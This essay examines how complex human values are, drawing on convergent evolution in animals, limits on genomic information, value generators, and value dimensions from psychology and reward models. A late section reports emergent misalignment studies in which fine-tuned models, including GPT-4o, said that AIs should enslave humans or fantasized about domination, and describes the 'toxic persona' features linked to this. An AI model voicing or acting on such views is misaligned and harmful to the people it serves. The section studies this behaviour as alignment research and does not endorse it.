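Eyes and citrate use aren't motives, but some behavior that people value also appears in distant lineages. Mammals, birds, many fish, some frogs and burying beetles care for their young, and their last common ancestor almost certainly did not. Play may also have evolved more than once. In the 1990s, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave floating bottles to eight octopuses, and two of them repeatedly blew a bottle away with jets of water so that the current brought it back. In a 2022 experiment by Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues, bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without any reward, and one bee did so 117 times.

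It's harder to find out what the animals want. Three well-studied cases show how difficult this is.

**Reciprocity in vampire bats.** A vampire bat can starve after about three nights without blood, and bats that have fed often regurgitate some for one that hasn't. Over two years, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson kept 20 captive bats from feeding, one at a time, on 48 days, and recorded which other bats helped. The amount a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as kinship in predicting how much it gave. Donors started the sharing more often than hungry bats did, so begging and harassment don't explain the sharing. The study's main weakness is that the bats chose their own partners, so some other feature of a relationship might explain why help went both ways.

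Reciprocity doesn't appear everywhere it would be beneficial. Kevin Clements and David Stephens tested blue jays in a repeated game where both birds would get more food in the long run by cooperating. The jays cooperated only when doing so also gave them more food immediately.

**Pair bonds in prairie voles.** Pair living is common in birds but rare in mammals. Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock found it in about 9% of the mammal species they surveyed in 2013, and inferred that it had evolved separately 61 times. Most work on the motive behind it uses prairie voles. In the standard test, researchers tie a vole's mate at one end of an enclosure and a stranger at the other, then measure how long the vole spends with each over three hours. Bonded voles usually spend more time with the mate.

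In earlier experiments, drugs that block the receptor for the hormone oxytocin prevented this preference, which suggested that the bond depends on one signal. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed voles without a working oxytocin receptor, and these voles still formed bonds. Other signals may have taken over during development. The result weakens a popular account of how the motive works, but it is some evidence that the same bond can develop in more than one way.

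In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for a piece of cucumber. The monkeys usually cooperated if a neighbor also got cucumber. If the neighbor got a grape, which capuchins like more, they often refused the exchange or rejected the food. Many people took this as evidence that the monkeys have a sense of fairness.

A monkey might also refuse food because it expected something better, regardless of what its neighbor got. Peter Roma and colleagues found in 2006 that capuchins rejected cucumber more often after receiving grapes themselves, but not after watching another monkey receive them. Brosnan and de Waal's group then ran a larger study that controlled for this and again found an effect of inequality. In 2017 Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees with and without a partner, and had either a person or a machine hand out the food. The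 chimpanzees refused more often when a person handed it out, but the partner made no difference, so they may have been disappointed in the person. Oded Ritov and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no overall evidence that animals refuse food because others get more. Fairness is therefore a weak example of a motive that recurs outside our species.

### Whether values have anything like optics

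The best reason to think so is that social life poses problems with solutions that don't depend on ancestry. Suppose that helping a partner costs c and benefits the partner by b, and that after each meeting the two meet again with probability w. If both always help, each can expect a total of

(b − c)/(1 − w)

A cheat whose partner stops helping after being exploited once gets b and then nothing. So helping pays if

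w > c/b

This condition applies to bats, fish and aliens. Similarly, by the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is how much the relative gains, and c is how much the helper loses. Young animals that die without help, and partners who meet repeatedly, are common enough for care and reciprocity to evolve many times. On this view, human values look miscellaneous because humans face many problems, but each value can be explained briefly by the problem it solves. The simulated norms of fair division fit the same pattern.

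The strongest reply is that these formulas describe behavior, whereas values are what someone wants for its own sake. An eye is useful because of what it does to light, so any organ that does the same thing works equally well. Many different motives could make a bat feed its neighbor, including affection, a running tally of favors, or discomfort at the sight of hunger. Selection may favor them almost equally as long as the hungry bat gets fed. Yet for people, the difference between a friend and someone who keeps a tally of favors is a large part of what friendship is. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about aliens with precise instincts for kinship and no general kindness.

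Repeated games also have many stable outcomes, including ones in which nobody helps. Cooperation can last when w > c/b, but that condition doesn't determine whether a population will reach cooperation or what rules its members will follow. The blue jays, for example, don't reach it. And much of what people care about, such as music and jokes, doesn't obviously solve any problem better than the alternatives would.

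Deciding how much detail to include is also harder for values than for eyes. We can judge an eye by how well the animal sees, and the direction of the retina hardly affects that, so we can ignore it. We could judge motives by reproductive success, but most people don't accept that as a measure of what matters. When people decide whether two versions of love differ in an important way, they rely on the values they're trying to describe.

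I think the comparison with eyes supports the view that the broad outlines of some human motives, especially care for children and loyalty to partners who return it, are probably simple to describe. The evidence is weaker for fairness, and it gives little indication of how much detail people would insist on keeping within each motive. Any inborn part of that detail has to come through the genome, whose size is known.

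## How much the genome can say about values

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence needs at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If we assume a cell that can read the sequence and a womb for it to grow in, describing everything inborn in a person's motives takes no more than that.

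The true figure must be much lower, because the same sequence also specifies teeth, livers and the immune system, and much of it seems to do very little. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) puts the share of the human genome under detectable selection below 15%. That share can hold at most 900 million bits, and probably holds fewer, since different sequences can have the same effect. But 900 million bits isn't a firm limit, because the rest of the genome may contain many variants whose effects are too weak to detect individually but large in total.

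Biologists have also asked how much of the sequence selection could have determined in the time available.

### Selected information

Hledík and colleagues measure this by comparing how evolution would turn out with selection and without it. Suppose that selection always puts one particular letter at each of n positions and has no effect anywhere else. Without selection, each of the four letters would turn up at those positions a quarter of the time, so selection has added 2n bits. More generally, let ψ(g) be the probability that evolution produces genome g with selection, and φ(g) the probability without it. The selected information, summed over all genomes, is

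D = Σ ψ(g) log₂(ψ(g)/φ(g))

D is larger the more repeatable evolution is. If every sequence of L bits would be equally likely without selection, the formula simplifies to

D = L − H

where H is the entropy of the results with selection, roughly the number of bits that still depend on chance. Accidents that survive in the genome are part of H, so they reduce the selected information.

They have the opposite effect on Kolmogorov complexity. A typical result takes about H bits to describe, plus up to as many as it takes to describe the probabilities themselves. Consider 1,000 sites with two possible variants each, written 0 and 1:

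| Effect of selection | Selected information | Description length of a typical result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits |
| Weakly favors 1 at every site | 88 bits | About 912 bits |
| Always produces 1 at every site | 1,000 bits | Almost none |
| Always produces the same string of coin flips | 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits |

The 88 bits come from a simulation by Hledík and colleagues of a population of 40, in which each favored variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection raised the chance of finding the favored variant at any given site from 50% to about 67%, which amounts to only 0.088 bits per site. But a typical individual had more than 670 favored variants, which would almost never happen without selection.

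Selected information can be high even when the description is short, or the reverse. A limit on how fast selection adds information therefore applies only to the part of human motives that selection determined, and doesn't limit the length of their full description. That part is also the most likely to turn out the same way if humans evolved again.

### Speed limits on selection

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how much information natural selection adds to the genome. He found that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces an old one. His figure for that loss gives a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura concluded that higher animals had gained around 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million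 years since the Cambrian began.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he had derived in 1995. He counts information by how narrowly a species' traits vary. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while everyone in another species has blue eyes, the second species has one bit more. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, he argues, a species can gain no more than about

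log₂(N/2)

bits per generation in the long run. For four offspring, that is one bit, and every trait of the species has to share it.

Worden applies the limit to brains. Animals with complex brains have existed for perhaps 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, that adds up to 10 million bits, which he treats as a rough upper limit on the design of any animal brain. The human brain's rapid growth took only the last 2 million years, so he concludes that other primates lack at most a few percent of our brain design. A few percent of 10 million bits is a few hundred thousand bits, about as much as the plain text of a short story. If Worden is right, selection cannot have added a long list of new motives to the ones we share with other apes.

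The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. Parents mix their genomes, and the less fit half of the children die. Among random genomes, the number of good bits varies by roughly √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by about that much. Mixing then restores the variation, and the next generation can gain as much again. For a genome with 10^8 useful bits, the gain could be 10,000 bits per generation.

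Worden replies that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, however good the others are. He also calculates how fast a new sense organ could evolve if it needs 40 bits and raises the number of offspring by 20%. If it evolves in ten steps of four bits, and each step raises the number of offspring by 2%, a step takes about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population. The whole organ then takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation.

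The objection is convincing for enzymes and new organs, but less so for traits that depend on thousands of genes with small and roughly additive effects, as many behavioral traits do. Hledík and colleagues also derive a limit that doesn't assume additive fitness:

gain per generation ≤ kNC

Here N is the population size, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if the species is asexual. C measures how much fitness varies. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half reproduces equally, C is one bit. In a sexual population of 10,000, the limit is then 20,000 bits per generation.

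They explain that the earlier limits were so much lower because Kimura and Worden had reasoned as if chance played no part in selection, which makes selection look less efficient than it can be. Suppose selection is so strong that only the carrier of one new variant reproduces. The variant takes over in a single generation, and the population gains just one bit for each bit of C. Most of the fitness variation has gone into making the variant spread quickly, but the final genome is the same however fast the variant spread. Under weak selection on many variants at once, the population can gain up to N bits for each bit of C.

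If N is 10,000 and C is only 0.03, selection could determine 10% of the human genome, or 600 million bits, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was strong and changing conditions probably reversed some of the gains. Their bound shows that selection could work much faster than Worden allows, but we don't know how fast it worked on brains.

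### The 25-megabyte limit

Copying errors destroy information, so they might also limit how much of it a species can keep. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate that amount for mammals:

1. If two parents have four children and two survive, selection removes half the possibilities, which is one bit per generation.
2. Each base has a chance of about 10^−8 of mutating per generation.
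3. Every harmful mutation eventually costs one death. A severe one kills its first carrier, while one with a 0.01% chance of killing may spread to 10,000 carriers before one dies of it.
4. Selection can therefore protect at most about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, but it didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai's version of the program suggested that the amount of genetic information a species can maintain scales with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. That would be 10^16 bases, millions of times the size of the genome. Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising readers not to cite the calculation.

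The LessWrong Wiki explains the error. It may take one death to remove a harmful mutation, but one death can remove many mutations. If people carry M harmful mutations on average, the less fit half of the population carries about √M more per person than the fitter half. Removing the less fit half therefore gets rid of about √M mutations per person. This assumes random mating and perfect removal of the least fit, which no real species has. Even so, Hledík and colleagues find that in typical populations genome size is probably a tighter limit than mutation.

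The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. In his example, a programmer can choose only a limited number of a program's bits, while many others are random or follow from earlier bits. The program depends on the random bits as well as the chosen ones, so counting the programmer's choices doesn't tell us how much information it takes to reproduce the program. The same reasoning applies to every speed limit on selection.

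Yudkowsky answered that each DNA base that matters needs protection from copying errors, whether chance or selection put it there. But a base can matter to human values without affecting reproduction. For example, selection would not have protected the difference between feeling affection and keeping track of favors if both kept our ancestors equally well fed. Such details would drift as mutations built up, so they might differ from person to person.

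### An estimate in textbooks

In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Roger Dearnaley estimates that an AI would have to read between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes to look after people acceptably. His estimate does not start from the genome.

For the low end, he considers zookeepers, who keep most species alive and breed many of them without fully understanding their biology. He supposes that an AI as capable as a person could look after one species after reading ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. At 5,000 characters a page, that's 100 million bytes. He gets a similar figure from parents. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 million bytes, can make a noticeable difference to how well people raise children, so he guesses that parents need ten times as much in total.

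For the high end, Dearnaley assumes a library of 100 books on each of 100 subjects relevant to human welfare, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology. Its 10 million pages come to roughly 10^11 bytes, or 10^12 with plenty of illustrations.

These are estimates of how much description would be enough, and a shorter one may exist. Much of a medical textbook, for example, might follow from human biology plus a wish to keep people healthy. The figures could also be too low, because parents and zookeepers bring a lot of unwritten knowledge to their reading, and parents, being human, can imagine how a child feels. Dearnaley makes up for this by giving his AI a language model that can predict what people would complain about, and he doesn't count the model's size because developers will build such models anyway. So the low end is the complexity of human values conditional on a model of human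 writing. A reader of the post suggests that this conditional figure is more relevant for AI trained on human data.

Language models give another rough upper bound. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that models with 8 billion parameters seem to have a decent approximation of what people mean by goodness. At one byte per parameter, that approximation and everything else the model has learned fit in 8 gigabytes.

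### Computing time and re-run histories

The high end of Dearnaley's estimate is more than 1,000 times the size of the human genome. Yet he also argues that the genome is an upper limit on the complexity of human values, leaving aside history and social context. Someone with the genomes of humans and a few crops, some basic biochemistry, data on the earth's climate and unlimited computing power could simulate whole societies and study what people want. He thinks this limit may be 10 or 100 times too high, because much of the genome has little effect and convergent evolution may make some human values predictable without the genome.

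The two figures are compatible because they allow different amounts of computing time. Similarly, in chess, a page or two of code is enough to find a perfect move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. The best programs that run on real machines are much longer because they contain millions of stored numbers for judging positions. Computer scientists write K^t(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Allowing more time can reduce K^t(x) but never increase it. Dearnaley wants a description for an AI only slightly more capable than people, which could not simulate a society atom by atom and would need most of the conclusions spelled out.

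The program that re-runs evolutionary histories, which Arbital excludes as unusable, is a more extreme case. It would run on a Turing machine (a very simple kind of computer) with perhaps 100 states and pick out one species relatively similar to us from a hundred billion. If the machine uses two symbols, it has 200 rules, which take about 1,730 bits to write down.

It isn't clear that so short a program could work at all. Suppose that human values depend on a million accidents, each an independent coin flip. A typical history would agree with ours on about 500,000 of them. The best of a hundred billion histories would agree on only about 503,000, and only one history in 2^1,000,000 would match on all of them. The program could keep running until it reached that history, but to stop there it would have to contain either a detailed description of humans or the number of the right run, which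 would be about a million bits long. With unlimited computing time, a program could work out things like the best lens for an underwater eye, but it would still need a record of what happened by chance. The 100-state machine is therefore possible only if a rough match to humanity is good enough, or if few accidents had a lasting effect on our values.

### Genes and learned concepts

None of these numbers measures what genes specify about motives. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that what genes specify must be fairly simple, because they have no way to refer to most of the things people care about.

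Suppose engineers want to train an AI that values trees. They expect it to learn the concept of a tree, but before training they can't write code that checks whether it is thinking about one, because they don't know where or how the network will encode the concept. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle with concepts such as death, family, cheating and status. A child's brain learns these concepts, and their details depend on the child's experience. So genes can't specify a circuit that produces fear whenever a person thinks about death.

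Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because nerves from the eyes and tongue connect to the brain in predictable places. Turner gives the example of a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers a reward. He concludes that what is inborn consists mostly of circuits like this, along with the brain's general layout and its rules for learning.

One reply is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in every brain, so genes could specify the location. Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop quite different brain areas but still care about other people. Another reply is that animals regulated hunger, temperature and mating long before they had brains that could learn much, so genes could connect new learning to these older signals from the body. Genes can also use a crude signal at the right moment, as when a newly hatched gosling follows the first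 large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns in detail what she looks like. These replies suggest that genes can influence learned concepts more than Turner's examples imply. But the mechanisms are simple, so the conclusion that the inborn part is short still holds.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejected the argument later that year. He pointed out that genes also build spines and hearts without any way to inspect the finished organ, because variants that build a better heart spread. This rebuts the claim that genes can't produce complicated things, but Turner's argument depends on a difference between hearts and learned concepts. A heart grows in the same place in everyone, while the location and encoding of a learned concept may vary.

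Miller's main evidence is that values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain some of the variation between people. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference. The main personality traits have a heritability of about 0.4, and Miller thinks each partly reflects a person's values, such as how rewarding they find company or new experiences. Even political and religious attitudes are moderately heritable. The heritability of general intelligence rises between childhood and adulthood, and Miller says this is common for behavioral traits. He thinks we should expect the opposite if genes only set up a few drives and people learned everything else from experience.

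The heritability of abstract values is good evidence that genes influence them, but it doesn't measure how much information the genes supply. A trait can be completely heritable because of a single gene with two variants, which takes one bit to record. Genes also specify that people have ten fingers, yet the heritability of finger number is low because most of the differences come from accidents. As Miller notes, behavior genetics explains variation and not how traits develop. A few simple drives that vary in strength could account for his findings. For example, if genes make novelty more rewarding for some people, those people may read different books, choose different friends and end up with different politics. Since adults choose more of their surroundings than children do, this process could also make heritability rise with age.

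### From generators to values

Even if Turner is right, human values can still be complex. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth addressed this in reply to someone who asked whether the small size of the genome contradicts the complexity thesis. The questioner had in mind an inborn part no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. Wentworth replied that this describes the *generators* of human values, the inborn drives and learning rules that turn experience into values, and that simple generators can produce complex values. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2007, when he wrote that a brain's algorithmic complexity starts to increase once it is exposed to its environment.

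Let g be a person's value generators, e their experience and v the resulting values. Then

K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + c

This is the earlier inequality for rules and histories, with a life in place of the history. The term for experience can be very large. Someone who reads a 500,000-character book every week for 50 years takes in 1.3 gigabytes of text, more than their genome could hold, even without counting everything they see and hear. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues more generally that physical limits on error repair restrict how fast evolution can pass information from the environment into the genome, and that learning gets around this restriction.

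*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels. The post draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, who says the inborn "steering system" in the brain stem would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe. At 50 characters per line, 5,000 lines would be 2 million bits, well below even Worden's limit for a brain. A second commenter objects that a short reward function puts no such limit on what a brain learns from it, because the training data also supplies information. But the commenter adds that effective learning methods favor simple solutions, so values probably contain only a small part of the information in that data.

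Suppose, for example, that genes specify a reward for sweetness in 1,000 bits, given the rest of the brain. One identical twin grows up in Naples and the other in Osaka. By middle age, each has firm opinions about which cakes belong to which holidays, what texture a filling should have, and which ingredients don't belong in a pastry. If writing down one twin's opinions takes 500 recipes of 1,000 characters, that's 4 million bits, or perhaps a million after compression. The twins have the same genes, so the differences between their tastes came from experience.

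Both twins still like sweet things. Almost any childhood leads to that, just as the ball in the funnel comes out of the spout whatever the coin flips were. The recipes, however, depend on which crops grew nearby, what merchants brought to the port and what somebody's grandmother liked to bake. At least some of what experience added has become part of what the twins want for its own sake. Treating the recipes as only a means to sweetness fails Arbital's test, because sugar water would supply the same sweetness and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for every dessert they know.

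How much of human value resembles the recipes is in dispute. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) takes an extreme position, in which values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and that low-level rewards then connect to behavior. The essay is, by its own description, speculative and probably wrong in many respects. Care for one's children seems closer to the liking for sweetness, since it appears in every society and in many other species. The details of honor, romance and justice vary between societies, and they could take far more bits to describe than the drives behind them.

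If most of the length of a description of human values comes from experience, those values could be complex even if selection had produced only a few tidy drives. The godshatter story would explain why we have the drives we do, but most of the accidents in the description would come from the history of cultures and individual lives. Wentworth concludes that, in that case, researchers who worked out the generators and gave an AI experience like ours would not have to write our values out, because the AI should arrive at values about as close to ours as those of another person from a similar background.

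## Counting the dimensions of human values

Psychologists summarize a person's values with about ten numbers, and AI researchers have found single directions inside language models that shift moral behavior on many subjects at once. Both results look like evidence that human values can be described briefly, though we might expect a long description if most people's values contain as much learned detail as the twins' opinions about pastry. The strength of that evidence depends on what the numbers and directions describe.

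### Schwartz's circle

In the 1970s the social psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of 18 values, one of goals in life and one of ways to behave. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and Bilsky later used this survey to look for structure among the values. They mapped the values, placing two close together if people who care about one tend to care about the other, and the values formed a circle.

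Schwartz eventually divided the circle into ten values. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* lists them as conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Neighboring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. Someone who prizes stimulation, for example, probably also prizes self-direction and cares less about security. A later version of the theory has 19 values. Researchers have validated the theory in over 80 countries, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, although results in China have been inconsistent.

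The number of values that researchers can tell apart depends on the questionnaire. The European Social Survey uses a short 21-question form, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that several analyses of its data could separate only seven values. The measures of those seven also failed a test of whether people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers in different countries. A difference between two countries' averages may therefore reflect how people answer questions more than what they care about.

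The scores are also noisy. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of 34 articles on Schwartz's values, cites a study of 17 countries in which the scale for openness to change had an internal consistency of 0.77, so roughly a quarter of the variation in the scores was noise. Still, the scores measure something. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* started with seven measures of values and dropped four because they were unreliable. Of the remaining three, Schwartz's newest questionnaire explained the most variation in helpfulness toward others, mental health and environmental behavior.

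### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory starts from five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People answering its standard questionnaire rate how relevant such concerns are to their moral judgments. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the theory in five studies with 11,496 participants. In the first study, none of the earlier models fit the answers adequately. A model with seven foundations fit better. It kept care and fairness, split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and split purity into purity and sanctity. Fitting the answers also required two broader factors above the seven and a general factor, which may partly reflect some people's tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content.

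The number of foundations differs in other samples. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports that five foundations were too many to fit 1,496 Dutch students' answers to a 20-question version of the questionnaire. Answers about sanctity and fairness, for instance, were very highly correlated. The same students' answers to a different questionnaire for the same theory did fit five foundations. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* notes that some researchers reduce the five to two, and that others have failed to find the five, especially outside Western countries. The number of foundations is small in all these analyses, but it varies too much to count as a fact about human morality.

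### Seven rules of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry began with theory and derived the number of moral rules from it. In Curry's account, morality is a set of solutions to the problems of cooperation that game theorists have identified, and there are at least seven types of problem. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven behaviors:

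- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favors
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting prior possession

People judged the behavior good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies.

That's strong evidence that these behaviors have moral approval almost everywhere, but much weaker evidence that morality consists of them. A search for seven cooperative behaviors can't find moral concerns unrelated to cooperation, which might include food taboos or duties to the dead.

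In *Moral Molecules* (2021), Curry and three colleagues suggested that the seven rules combine like chemical elements. They found an example of each of the 21 possible pairs. Queuing, for instance, combines fair division with respect for possession. If larger combinations also count, the seven rules give 2^7 − 1 = 127 possibilities, so a short list could generate a long and varied one. This is the best candidate so far for a rule behind a miscellany like Frankena's. But the researchers proposed each pairing and then looked for a match, and with all of human culture to choose from, they were likely to find one.

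The pairings also leave a lot undecided. Gavelkind, the custom of dividing an estate equally among sons, combines family duty with fair division. Primogeniture, where the eldest inherits everything, combines family duty with property. Both are on the list, but a family can't follow both, so a description of a society's values has to specify which one it follows, who counts as a son, and what happens to the daughters.

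People's scores on general moral values also poorly predict their particular choices. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* found this using the moral foundations questionnaire in two studies and a questionnaire based on Curry's theory in a third.

### The most a questionnaire can reveal

Schwartz's longest current questionnaire has 57 questions with six possible answers each. A completed copy therefore holds at most

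57 × log₂ 6 ≈ 147 bits

and the answers can't have more than 57 dimensions, however complicated the person is. Rokeach's two rankings hold about 105 bits. Reducing such answers to ten scores is a real compression, but of something that was already tiny compared with the millions of bits that human values are claimed to take.

These methods also detect a value only if people differ on it. Nearly all parents would rather their child lived than died. A question about this would get the same answer from almost everyone, so it couldn't correlate with other answers or show up as a dimension. Heritability has the same limitation because it measures only how much of the variation between people is genetic. The number of fingers has low heritability, even though genes shape it, because few people differ in it for genetic reasons.

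A model with a few factors captures only part of the differences between people's answers. Suppose that answers to a question correlate at 0.6 with the value it's meant to measure. That value then explains 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the answers. The other 64% is partly noise and partly opinions about that particular question. The model can still fit very well, because a good fit means that the factors account for the correlations between questions. It leaves out details such as someone's view about one particular promise to one particular friend.

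### Principal components of preferences

AI companies collect much larger samples of human judgment. To train a chatbot, they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A *reward model* then learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for structure in 550,000 such comparisons, some of which came from an AI judge and not from people. The method has three steps:

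1. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smallest model.
2. For every comparison, a program subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list.
3. The program finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. These are the *principal components*.

Each component can serve as a crude reward model. With the smallest model, the first component alone picked the better answer 73.5% of the time on a standard test, about as often as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Other components were more specialized. One picked the funnier answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary model, though this was the best of 100 components on a small test.

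Luo and colleagues then combined the top 100 components to fit a new preference, using only five examples of it. The combination was right 90% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the ordinary model. However, 100 random directions combined in the same way were right 85% of the time, so with this model most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the principal components.

Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 of the 2,048 components. The tests covered only a handful of broad categories, such as humor and scientific rigor, so this doesn't establish that 100 components contain most of the variation in human preferences. The researchers leave open whether the last components are noise or "meaningful subtleties". A footnote to *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* quotes a result from another study, in which four components reproduced nearly the full effect of training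 a model on preferences but contained only about 15% of the total variation. A few components can therefore be enough for a task even when most of the variation is in the others.

The studies do support the claim that one person's preferences take little information to describe once a program has a good model of everyone else's. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a reward model that learns from a single user's answers needs more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Luo and colleagues needed five examples per preference because they started with components from the whole data set. The two tasks differ, so the ratio between these numbers means little, but we'd expect the second number to be smaller if people share most of what a reward model has to learn.

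### Emergent misalignment

Another line of evidence comes from fine-tuning language models, which means training them further. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every solution contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

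The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. A natural explanation is that the model has some general representation of good and bad conduct, which the training shifts.

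Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something like this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, each corresponding to a direction. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning and tested what each one did. Ten controlled misalignment most strongly, and the strongest of these was one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

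The representation seems to exist before the harmful training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had an ordinary model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was careful. The differences in internal activity gave four main directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, for each of four subjects. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf blocked these directions during harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The experiments cover only one model, and blocking the directions also kept it from learning the bad advice in the training data, so the block didn't only stop misalignment from spreading.

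Other recent results make a single axis of good and evil less likely:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than fine-tuning ever did. But the three strongest features in another model led to different kinds of misalignment. One produced fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another strict rules about gender, and the third calls to mass action.
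- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions that come from different training data. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code the figure was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it *worse*, raising its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.
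- In the same study, misalignment was stronger on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Changing the format of that data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the effect by about half on average.
- *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads less on tasks that the model has learned less well.
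- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the whole effect more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the responses.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the directions may represent stock characters. A villain in a story is usually cruel, dishonest and hungry for power, so a model that learns from stories will link these traits whether or not any moral principle connects them.

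### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* puts low dimension to practical use. The post concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out what someone wants by watching what they do. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved that the program has enough demonstrations if their number m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features that the person might care about, ε is the error we can tolerate, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the person looks. The post assumes ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives:

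| How far ahead the person looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

With 10 features instead of 1,000, the requirement falls by a factor of 177, which the post rounds to 200. The post concludes that if learning human values takes 20 billion demonstrations, "we are doomed", and that only the narrow channels it attributes to evolution make alignment possible.

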